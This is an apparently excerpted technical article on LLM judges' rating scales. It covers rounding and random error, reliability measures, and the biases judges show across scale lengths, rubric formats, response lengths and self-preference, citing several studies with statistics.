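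exp(−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2)) = exp(1.03) ≈ 2.8.

If the judge gave all ten levels equally often, the result would be 10.

The derivation above also works for bins of unequal size. When quality is evenly spread and the judge sorts answers correctly, the share of variance retained is 1 minus the sum of the cubes of the bins' shares. For shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, this is 1 − (0.027 + 0.125 + 0.008), or 0.84, compared with 0.99 for ten equal bins. Putting 2.8 into 1 − 1/v² gives 0.87, which is slightly too high because unequal bins lose more variance. The developer also has only two useful cut-offs, one that keeps the best 70% of answers and one that keeps the best 20%, so they cannot select the best half.

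This judge also shows why closeness in value is a poor test of a rating. The worst answer, with a quality of 0, gets a 7, or 0.778. The average gap over all answers is 0.38, almost seven times the proposition's limit. Yet the judge never puts a worse answer above a better one, and its ratings retain most of the variance. Conversely, if every answer has a quality between 0.78 and 0.88, rounding down gives them all a 7. No gap exceeds 0.11, but the ratings contain no information about which answer is better.

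### Scale lengths in research on people

Lloyd's and Cohen's formulas apply unchanged to a model judge because they depend only on how quality is distributed and where the boundaries between levels are. Results from experiments with human raters apply less directly because they also depend on how people respond to a longer scale.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, mostly students, rated five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 with two levels, 0.94 with eight or nine, and 0.90 with 101.

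Rounding can't explain the decline at 101 levels, since finer bins retain more variance. Random error is a possible cause. In simulations from *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025), long scales did worse only when random error grew with the number of levels. The response format may also have contributed, because Preston and Colman's participants circled a printed number on the shorter scales but wrote their own on the longest.

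Preston and Colman also compared each person's total over the five aspects with an overall rating from 0 to 100. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.85 for two to four levels and from 0.87 to 0.89 for scales with more levels, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The squared correlation with two levels was 87% of its value with 101 levels. The formulas predict only 64% to 75% for a single two-level rating, and the result was probably higher because five yes-or-no ratings add up to a total with six possible values.

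Preston and Colman found the best results overall with seven, nine or ten levels. They relate the success of scales with around seven levels to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 proposal that people can distinguish only about seven items at once. A limit on human short-term memory is no reason to expect the same number to work best for a language model, and Preston and Colman advise caution in applying their results to other raters and scales.

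Another experiment, reported in Dawes (2008), *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, also tests whether people round down. Interviewers asked members of the public eight questions by telephone, and separate groups of 300, 250 and 185 people answered on 5-, 7- and 10-point scales respectively. If people rounded down, the five-point scale should give the lowest average after conversion to a common range, because its steps are the widest. With evenly spread opinions, its average would be more than half a point out of ten below the ten-point average. Instead, the five- and seven-point averages agreed, and the ten-point average was 0.3 points lower. The spread of the answers hardly differed between the scales.

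So people don't simply round a fixed opinion to whatever scale they see. The same may be true of model judges, since Kim and colleagues found that changing only the scale moved some judges' scores by more than rounding could easily explain.

Over the eight questions, Dawes's respondents used an average of 2.9 different points on the 5-point scale, 3.6 on the 7-point scale and 4.0 on the 10-point scale. Some survey researchers argue for short scales because the percentage of points used falls as scales get longer. The user-research firm MeasuringU replies that the number of points used still rises, and that people have little reason to use the whole scale when the questions are so similar.

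It also reports an experiment in which groups of 54 to 66 people answered the same two questions about insurance websites on scales of different lengths. The published counts give an effective 2.2 levels on the three-point scale, 3.0 on the five-point scale, 4.6 on the seven-point scale and 6.5 on the eleven-point scale. The share of answers at the top level fell from 64% on the three-point scale to 30% on the eleven-point scale, so the longer scale separated favourable opinions that the shorter one merged.

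A model judge may spread its ratings differently, but a developer can calculate its effective number of levels from any batch of its ratings. When GPT-4o rated code samples for educational value, up to 90% of the samples got a 1 or a 2. At that share, the five-point scale has at most 2.9 effective levels.

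## Random error and the number of levels

The rounding formulas assume that a judge rates an answer the same way every time, but when a judge samples its ratings, they vary between calls. This random error limits the value of extra levels. A scale that can separate 0.77 from 0.78 is of little use if the judge's estimate moves by 0.10 between calls.

### Measuring repeatability

The share of items that get the same rating twice is the simplest measure of repeatability, but it is a poor way to compare scales. Two random ratings agree half the time on a scale with two equally common levels and a tenth of the time on a scale with ten. Uneven use of the levels raises chance agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, describe two raters who use two labels and both give the same label to 95% of items. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so observed agreement of 90%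 would be slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when ratings always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On a numerical scale, it can also penalize a gap of three levels more than a gap of one.

The intraclass correlation instead splits the variance of the ratings into parts:

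ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance).

Item variance comes from consistent differences between items, and rater variance comes from some raters giving higher ratings overall. The residual is the remaining variance. Suppose one rater gives three answers 2, 5 and 8, and another gives them 4, 7 and 10. The Pearson correlation between their ratings is 1, but the item variance is 9, the rater variance is 2 and the residual is 0, so the ICC is 9/11, or 0.82.

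When a single judge rates the same items several times, each round counts as a rater. The rounds should have nearly the same average, so the rater variance is close to zero and the ICC measures the judge's reliability. A bias towards long answers recurs in every round, so it enters the ICC as a consistent difference between items.

Reliability also limits how closely ratings can follow true quality. Write each rating as T + E, where T is the average rating the judge would give the answer over many calls and E is random error unrelated to T or to true quality Q. The random error adds to the spread of the ratings but not to their covariance with Q, so

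correlation(rating, Q) = correlation(T, Q) × √reliability.

Because the correlation between T and Q cannot exceed 1, a single rating's correlation with Q cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. For a judge with a reliability of 0.64, the maximum is 0.80, even if the judge's long-run averages match true quality perfectly. If quality is measured by human scores that have random error of their own, the observed correlation is further multiplied by the square root of those scores' reliability.

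Estimating random error requires more than one rating per item, because a single run cannot separate it from a judge's consistent reaction to a particular answer (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

### How repeatable judges are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models rate each of 58 answers 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so their ratings can correlate with true quality at no more than 0.76 and 0.88, respectively. Repeated ratings of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. The difference between single ratings of two equally good answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so a 9 is weak evidence that an answer is better than one rated 8.

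The ICCs were low partly because the answers were so similar. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4. Consistent differences between answers accounted for 55% of the variance, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. If that standard deviation had been 2 points, the same random error (a variance of 0.36) would have given a reliability of 4 / (4 + 0.36), or 0.92.

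*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much such a coefficient can depend on the items. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers to science questions against lists of ten claims. Zhu then computed KR-20, which measures whether the entries on a checklist rank the answers alike. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

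The square-root rule needs a reliability based on how much repeated ratings of the same answer vary. KR-20 instead treats inconsistency between checklist entries as error. Putting the KR-20 value of 0.522 into the rule would cap the correlation with the correct totals at 0.72, but the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.92.

Stronger judges are not always much more repeatable. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 solutions to an astrodynamics problem five times each. The ICC for a single rating was 0.748 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.87), which caps the rating's correlation with any other measure at somewhere between 0.77 and 0.93.

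A judge's accuracy can also be far below the cap set by its reliability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, from 0 to 1,000. Variation between repeats made up only 7.8% of the total variance, with a standard deviation of about 43 points. For nine of the judges, a single score had a reliability of at least 0.80, so their correlation with true quality could have reached 0.89. But all 12 judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56.

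Random error in the human scores explains some of that shortfall. Two trained people scored every essay in four sets of English essays. Across the sets, the correlation with the first person's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 for the best judge and from 0.62 to 0.77 for the second person. But the judges' own random error explains little of the shortfall, and Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the ratings makes them more stable but not as accurate as a second person's.

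Repeatability varies with the task as well as the model. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each. When the models labelled summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with their sources, alpha was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly repeatable on coherence and factual consistency but not on fluency. Fluency ratings may have been less repeatable because most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which would leave little real variation to detect.

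Fewer levels do not guarantee more repeatable ratings. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) sampled five ratings per item from GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters. Yes-or-no answers and a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" were generally less consistent, with a lower alpha, than numbers from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Only Mistral's ratings were about equally consistent on all four scales. These models are now old, and the scales differed in whether they used words or numbers as well as in their number of levels.

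Much of the random error comes from temperature, a setting the developer controls that determines how random sampling is. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 and found that it accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. At 0, the six cheapest judges had reliabilities from 0.90 to 1.00, but some variation can remain. When Yagubyan had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers, 13.9% of its verdicts differed from its majority choice at a temperature of 1, and 7.9% still did at 0. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small differences in how the provider's servers do the calculation.

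Greedy decoding can turn random error into bias, so more repeatable ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Without sampling, the three models' accuracy on the factual-consistency labels fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, each no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

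### Rounding beside random error

Suppose a judge estimates quality on a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and it rounds each one to the nearest of v equally spaced levels. The step between levels is 1/(v − 1). If the estimates fall evenly within the steps, the rounding error has a standard deviation of step/√12. Unrelated errors combine by their squares, so

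total error = √(0.10² + step²/12).

With five levels, the step is 0.25, the rounding error is 0.072 and the total error is 0.123. The total falls to 0.105 with ten levels and 0.100 with 100. Going from five levels to ten therefore reduces the total by 15%, while going from ten to 100 reduces the ten-level total by only 5%. No scale can bring the total below 0.10, because the random error alone is that large.

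The result depends on how large the random error is:

| Random error | Total, 5 levels | Total, 10 levels | Total, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| 0.06 | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.203 | 0.200 |

Rounding raises the total error by 4% when the step between levels equals the standard deviation of the random error, and by 15% when the step is twice as large. A developer who accepts a 4% increase therefore needs about 11 levels for a random error of 0.10, 18 for 0.06 and 34 for 0.03.

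The calculation assumes that the judge uses every level and has no bias, and that the ends of the scale don't cut off any errors. It also assumes that random error is the same on every scale. That assumption favours long scales if judges' repeat ratings are less consistent on very long ones, as those of Preston and Colman's participants were.

Real judges can vary less than the one in the example. On a scale from 1 to 5 for teaching videos, *EduPanel* (2026) found an average standard deviation between runs of 0.13 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.25 for a GPT model, or 0.03 and 0.06 of the four-point range. Sunkavalli's essay scores varied by 0.04 of the range and Yagubyan's ratings by 0.07.

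Given those figures, a longer scale could reduce the error somewhat. If Yagubyan's judges gave whole numbers, their 0.60-point variation already includes rounding, which adds 1/12 of a squared point to the variance. Even an unlimited number of levels would then reduce the variation only to √(0.36 − 0.083), or 0.53 points, a drop of about 12%. This is a rough estimate because most of the ratings were close to the top of the scale. For a judge with a random error of 0.03, going from ten levels to 100 would remove almost a third of the combined error.

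That reduction is useful only if rounding and random error are the main problems. Even after Sunkavalli averaged three scores per essay, the judges' scores typically differed from the human scores by 0.165 to 0.243 of the range. The rounding error of a ten-level scale would raise a gap of 0.165 only to 0.168.

### Ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people on three scales. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral-7B, rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Six benchmarks supplied 25 items each. The students used the scales in separate sessions about a week apart, with the items in a new random order each time.

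The main measure was the ICC between the students' and the models' average ratings of each item. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average gap between the two groups was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the range, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that model judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

Every scale in the study allowed fractions, so the study tests how the range of numbers affects ratings, not how the number of levels does. For instance, the prompt for rating chat answers from 0 to 5 allows one decimal place, which gives 51 possible ratings. The result is therefore not evidence that six levels are better than 11 or 101. Rounding can't explain why 0–10 came last either, because that scale allowed more possible ratings than 0–5.

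The best range also differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What raters assessed | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Response to a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Summary of a news article | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
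| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale was best on four of the six benchmarks, and 0–100 was best on STS-B. The 0–10 scale was best on MT-Bench but worst on the other five. Results did not steadily improve as the range became shorter or longer.

Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around the ICC of 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for the other two scales. A test that compared the scales item by item would be more sensitive, since the same raters judged the same items on each scale. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the interval around MT-Bench's 0.517 is wider, from about 0.17 to 0.75. The reversals on MT-Bench and STS-B could easily be due to chance.

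All six models agreed more closely with the students on 0–5 than on 0–10, but this is weaker evidence for 0–5 than six independent comparisons would be, because every comparison uses the same students' ratings. Those ratings may have caused the difference. Agreement among the models was slightly higher on 0–10 (0.950) than on the other scales. Among the six male students, agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while among the six female students it hardly changed. Agreement with the models also fell much more for the male students (from 0.839 to 0.751) than for the female students (from 0.831 to 0.805). A few men who rated inconsistently in one session could have produced much of the drop on 0–10.

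Random error in the models may also have affected the ranking. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. Gemini's ICC with the students on the 0–100 scale was 0.766, 0.768, 0.704 and 0.784 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1. This 0.080 range exceeds the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales in the main result. Both models did better on 0–5 than on 0–10 at every temperature, but these comparisons again used the same human ratings.

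Agreement among the six models depended much more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.969 for STS-B and 0.963 for ToxiGen, but only 0.632 for MT-Bench and 0.573 for SummEval. Agreement on the last two was only slightly higher on the 0–10 scale (0.678 and 0.628) and the 0–100 scale (0.684 and 0.601). The students agreed far better on the same items, at 0.899 for MT-Bench and 0.930 for SummEval on the 0–5 scale, so a lack of variation between the answers can't fully explain the models' low agreement.

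If these figures describe the reliability of each group's average, as Li and colleagues' wording suggests, part of that gap comes from group size, because averaging twelve students cancels out more random error than averaging six models. The standard formula gives six such students a reliability of about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, still well above the models.

Each model's ratings also agreed less across the three scales on these tasks. The average ICC was 0.74 on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral to 0.87 for Llama, compared with about 0.95 on both STS-B and ToxiGen. Some of the inconsistency is probably random error, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and a second run on the same scale would also have changed some ratings.

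### Round numbers on long scales

In an earlier experiment, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara varied the number of levels (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024). They had GPT-4 rate the summaries in SummEval in whole numbers and compared its ratings with experts' using Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how often two sets of ratings put a pair of items in the same order. Averaged over four qualities of the summaries, τ was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10 and 0.383 from 1 to 100.

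The rounding argument is consistent with the gain from five levels to ten, but not with the fall from ten to 100. Most of the fall was in relevance, where τ dropped from 0.462 to 0.339. Fluency also dropped, from 0.366 to 0.308, while consistency hardly changed and coherence rose slightly. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because Stureborg and colleagues ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0. At other settings, GPT-4's ratings did vary considerably across repeated samples, with an alpha of 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human raters.

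The 1–100 scale also had far fewer than 100 levels in practice. Most of the 64,000 ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell between 70 and 100, and almost none fell between 1 and 60. The ratings peaked at 90, 95 and other multiples of 5. A judge that gave only multiples of 5 from 70 to 100 would have seven levels.

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference when a language model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered at multiples of 5. The most common score across the paper's datasets was 65, below the range that Stureborg's models favoured, so the preferred part of the scale is not the same for every model and task.

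Rounding to multiples of 5 loses little precision by itself. If a judge used every multiple from 0 to 100, the step would be 0.05 of the range, and a random error of 0.10 would grow only to 0.101. A judge loses more precision by giving the same few ratings to many answers of different quality.

Newer models still favour certain numbers. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of answers a 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Many of the answers were correct, so this may be partly deserved. But on an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0 and seldom used the maximum. A 7.0 on that scale converts to 80 out of 100, whereas a 5 on the ordinary scale converts to 100. When the prompt told the model to give fully correct answers the maximum, the share of maths scores that differed from their 0–5 equivalents by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%.

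*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from models grading Thai bar-exam essays in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, so its scores for them had at most two effective levels, although its written explanations were coherent and followed the marking guide. In a larger set of 150 scores, its only other values were a few at 1.5 and 5.5. Another judge used values from 4 to 10 on the same 15 essays, so the scale allowed finer distinctions that Haiku did not make.

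## Systematic bias in the numbers judges give

Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error but leaves bias in place. If a judge overrates a certain kind of answer by 1 point and has a random error of 0.6 points, its typical error on those answers is √(1² + 0.6²), or 1.17 points. Averaging five ratings lowers that to 1.04, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 1.00. A longer scale doesn't remove the bias either, because it only lets the judge express the overrated value more exactly.

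### Shifts, squeezed ranges and irrelevant features

Suppose a student writes four answers to one question. Answer B is much longer than the others, but the extra length doesn't make it better. A lenient judge adds 1 point to every answer's score. A second judge pulls scores towards 5, giving an answer of quality Q a score of 3 + 0.4Q. A third scores short answers correctly but adds 3 points to long ones.

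| | True quality | Lenient | Squeezed, before rounding | Squeezed, rounded | Favours length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 |
| B (long) | 6 | 7 | 5.4 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 6.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Kept at a threshold of 7 | C, D | B, C, D | none | none | B, C, D |
| Top half | C, D | C, D | C, D | C, D | B, D |
| Best answer | D | D | D | C or D | B |
| Advantages of A, B, C, D | −1.60, 0, 0.53, 1.07 | same | same | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | −1.65, 0.99, 0.11, 0.55 |

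The lenient judge lets B past the threshold but changes nothing else. A developer needs a sample of items with trusted scores to measure the shift, and can then raise the threshold to 8. If the judge added 2 points, C and D would both get a 9, the highest level, and no later adjustment could separate them.

With the squeezed range, nothing reaches 7, yet the order survives. The advantages survive too, before rounding, because squeezing shrinks each answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. For any rating R = a + bQ with b above zero,

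(R − mean R) / SD(R) = (Q − mean Q) / SD(Q).

Rounding breaks this equality. C and D both become 6, so the student no longer learns to prefer D. Stretching the ratings back to their original range would fix the threshold, but C and D would still have the same rating.

Squeezing also gives random error more influence. A one-point difference in quality becomes 0.4 points here, less than the random error of about 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured on a ten-level scale. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the difference and the error by the same factor. This division cancels only a linear squeeze, so a judge that compresses just the top of the range changes the advantages even without rounding.

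With the bias towards length, B passes the threshold, enters the top half and becomes the highest-rated answer. Its advantage rises from 0 to 0.99, the largest in the group.

Such a bias can cancel out when all the answers in a group share the feature. If a judge overrates everything about medicine by a point, the ratings of all the answers to a medical question rise equally, and their advantages don't change. But a developer who filters a mixed dataset with those ratings will keep too many medical examples.

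### Favourite numbers

Judges can favour particular digits on short scales, as well as bunching at round numbers on long ones. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this preference by asking judges for random numbers. It used ChatGPT to write 100 versions of a request for a random integer in the scale's range, kept the ten whose text was most predictable to the judge, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each level. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B favoured the highest numbers, Gemma-2-9B both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B favoured 1. The pattern also depended on the range and on whether the request followed a description of the grading task.

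The correction compares those probabilities with an even spread. For each level y,

B(y) = log U − log P(y),

where U is the even share (0.20 with five levels) and P(y) is the judge's average probability for y. When the judge later rates an item, the software adds λ·B(y) to the logit of each level. Suppose a judge picks 4 with a probability of 0.40 when it should be 0.20. B(4) is then −0.69, and with λ at 0.5, the logit for 4 falls by 0.35. This multiplies its weight by 0.71 before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

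Asato and colleagues used the expected score as the final rating and compared it with human scores. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the five judges. Contextual calibration, an older method, measures the judge's preference from its ratings of meaningless inputs such as "N/A".

| What judges rated | Uncorrected | Random numbers | Random numbers with task description | Contextual calibration |
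|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

The largest gain was on sentence similarity, and it came mostly from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470 with the task description. The other four judges gained 0.02 on average. Contextual calibration did better on two of the four tasks.

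On helpfulness, the method made little difference because it measured the judges' bias when they were asked for random numbers, which differed from their bias when rating answers. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 out of 4, although people most often gave a 4. The judges seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction raised the probability of a 3 further.

The correction requires access to the judge's logits and a set of items with human scores for choosing λ. Asato and colleagues used between 208 and 1,500 such items per task. Even with that many, searching a wider range of λ sometimes made the results worse. Allowing values up to 10 instead of 1 lowered the average correlation on summaries from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the tuning items was not the best on the others.

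### Scales on which 1 is excellent

If a judge follows the descriptions in a rubric, it shouldn't matter which number stands for which description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing scales, so that on the five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They subtracted each reversed rating from 6 to make it comparable with the ordinary rating, and counted how often the two matched.

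Some ratings would differ between runs even if the scale stayed the same, so the researchers also ran the ordinary scale twice. They measure bias as the agreement between the two ordinary runs minus the agreement between the ordinary and reversed runs. On the SummEval summaries, this bias was 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for GPT-5.4. The two models had similar agreement after reversal (80.8% and 81.9%), but Gemma repeated its own ratings 97.7% of the time on the ordinary scale, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.4.

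The study covered seven judges and five benchmarks at a temperature of 0. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 25 of them, the drop was over 2 points and its confidence interval was entirely above zero. The largest drop was 33.3 points, for Gemma on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were steadiest when checking a summary's facts against its source and least steady on coherence or relevance, where the judge has less to check against.

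These drops don't show how far or in which direction the ratings moved. A bias toward high numbers would produce them, but so would occasional mistakes in using an unfamiliar scale.

Averaging the ordinary and converted reversed ratings is a natural correction that needs one extra call and no human labels. If an answer deserves a 4 and the judge's numbers run half a point too high, the judge gives it 4.5 on the ordinary scale. On the reversed scale the right number is 2, so the judge gives 2.5, which converts to 3.5. The average is 4. The errors cancel completely only if they are the same size on both scales.

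The average of one ordinary and one reversed rating agreed better with human scores than a single ordinary rating did in 13 of 14 tests, by at most 0.04 in rank correlation. On three benchmarks of paired answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 tests, by up to 3.3 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from having two ratings instead of one. To check, Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with the average of two ordinary ratings and of two reversed ratings, for four judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 settings. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with the mixed average than with two ordinary ratings but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed ones, so the reversed scale worked better than the ordinary one for that judge and benchmark.

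### Rubric order, labels and reference answers

A developer can reorder or relabel the levels of a scale without changing what each level means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with five judges at a temperature of 0. The baseline prompt listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order and contained no model answer. The table gives the percentage of ratings that differed from the baseline on the 2,780 answers in BiGGen Bench.

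| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters E to A as labels | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals as labels | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer rated 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

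The percentages include random error because the researchers did not subtract the changes that a second baseline run would have produced. In the scale-reversal study, repeated ratings on the same benchmark differed in 6% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-5-mini, also at a temperature of 0. Prompt changes therefore account for most of the percentage in some table entries but may not in others.

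Most of the changed ratings moved by a single level, with little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 at baseline and between 0.563 and 0.595 after the changes to order and labels. Changing the rubric can thus alter which items pass a threshold even when overall agreement with people looks the same. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as descending order or letters. The best choice varied with the judge and benchmark, so a developer would need human scores to find it.

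Adding a reference answer changed the most ratings. Not all of that change is bias, since the judge can also learn from a good answer what to look for. Adding one rated 5 gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. When the reference answer was rated lower, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to rate the answers they were grading close to the reference's rating. Developers who include a reference answer should therefore use an excellent one.

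### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Central tendency, a preference for middle ratings, is a common form of squeezing. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in a medical test in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinical scores run from 0, for a drawing that isn't recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The researchers selected 597 drawings, about 100 at each score, so that a judge could not do well by favouring the most common score.

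GPT-5's scores were within one level of the human score for 92% of drawings, about the same as an image model trained on the task (91%). Its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that they had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also avoided the extremes.

On a scale from 0 to 5, errors at the ends can only go towards the middle. Mistakes in the human scores add to the effect, since some drawings labelled 5 deserve a 4. The trained image model uses the same scale and erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so the limits of the scale explain much of the pattern but not all.

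Stretching GPT-5's scores would not correct them. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings labelled 4 and 22 of those labelled 5, so its top score did not separate the two groups. On average, its scores also rose with the human scores only slightly less steeply than the image model's did, with a difference in slope of 0.049.

Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, helped more. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings labelled 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those labelled 0. The researchers also suspected that medical language was making the model cautious, but when they removed it, accuracy on drawings labelled 5 fell to 5%.

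Zhang, Elluri and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned to avoid extremes from human raters, but they did not test this. Judges do not avoid the top of every scale. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 in the study of rubric order, and GPT-5-mini gave most answers the maximum in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. A correction that pushes ratings outwards could therefore make them more accurate on one task and less accurate on another. Fitting such a correction requires trusted scores from the same task, with enough items at both ends of the scale.

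### Length

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that all except Skywork favoured long answers. The grading method may also matter. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges scored answers against a detailed rubric and did not give the longest answers higher scores for their length. Short answers covered the whole range of quality.

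Comparing a judge's average ratings for long and short answers is not enough to measure its length bias, because long answers may be better. Suppose a judge rates long answers 7.2 on average and short ones 6.4, while careful human raters give them 6.6 and 6.2. Half of the judge's 0.8-point gap then reflects a difference in quality, and subtracting all of it would penalise long answers for being better. To separate bias from quality, a developer needs trusted scores for answers of different lengths, or pairs of answers with the same content and different amounts of padding. With either, a regression can estimate how much the judge adds for length at a given quality, and the developer can subtract that amount.

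### A judge's own answers and its relatives'

Answer quality also complicates tests of whether judges favour their own answers, because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison that ignores quality can be. Models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 comparisons. No judge assessed its own answers, only those of other models in its family.

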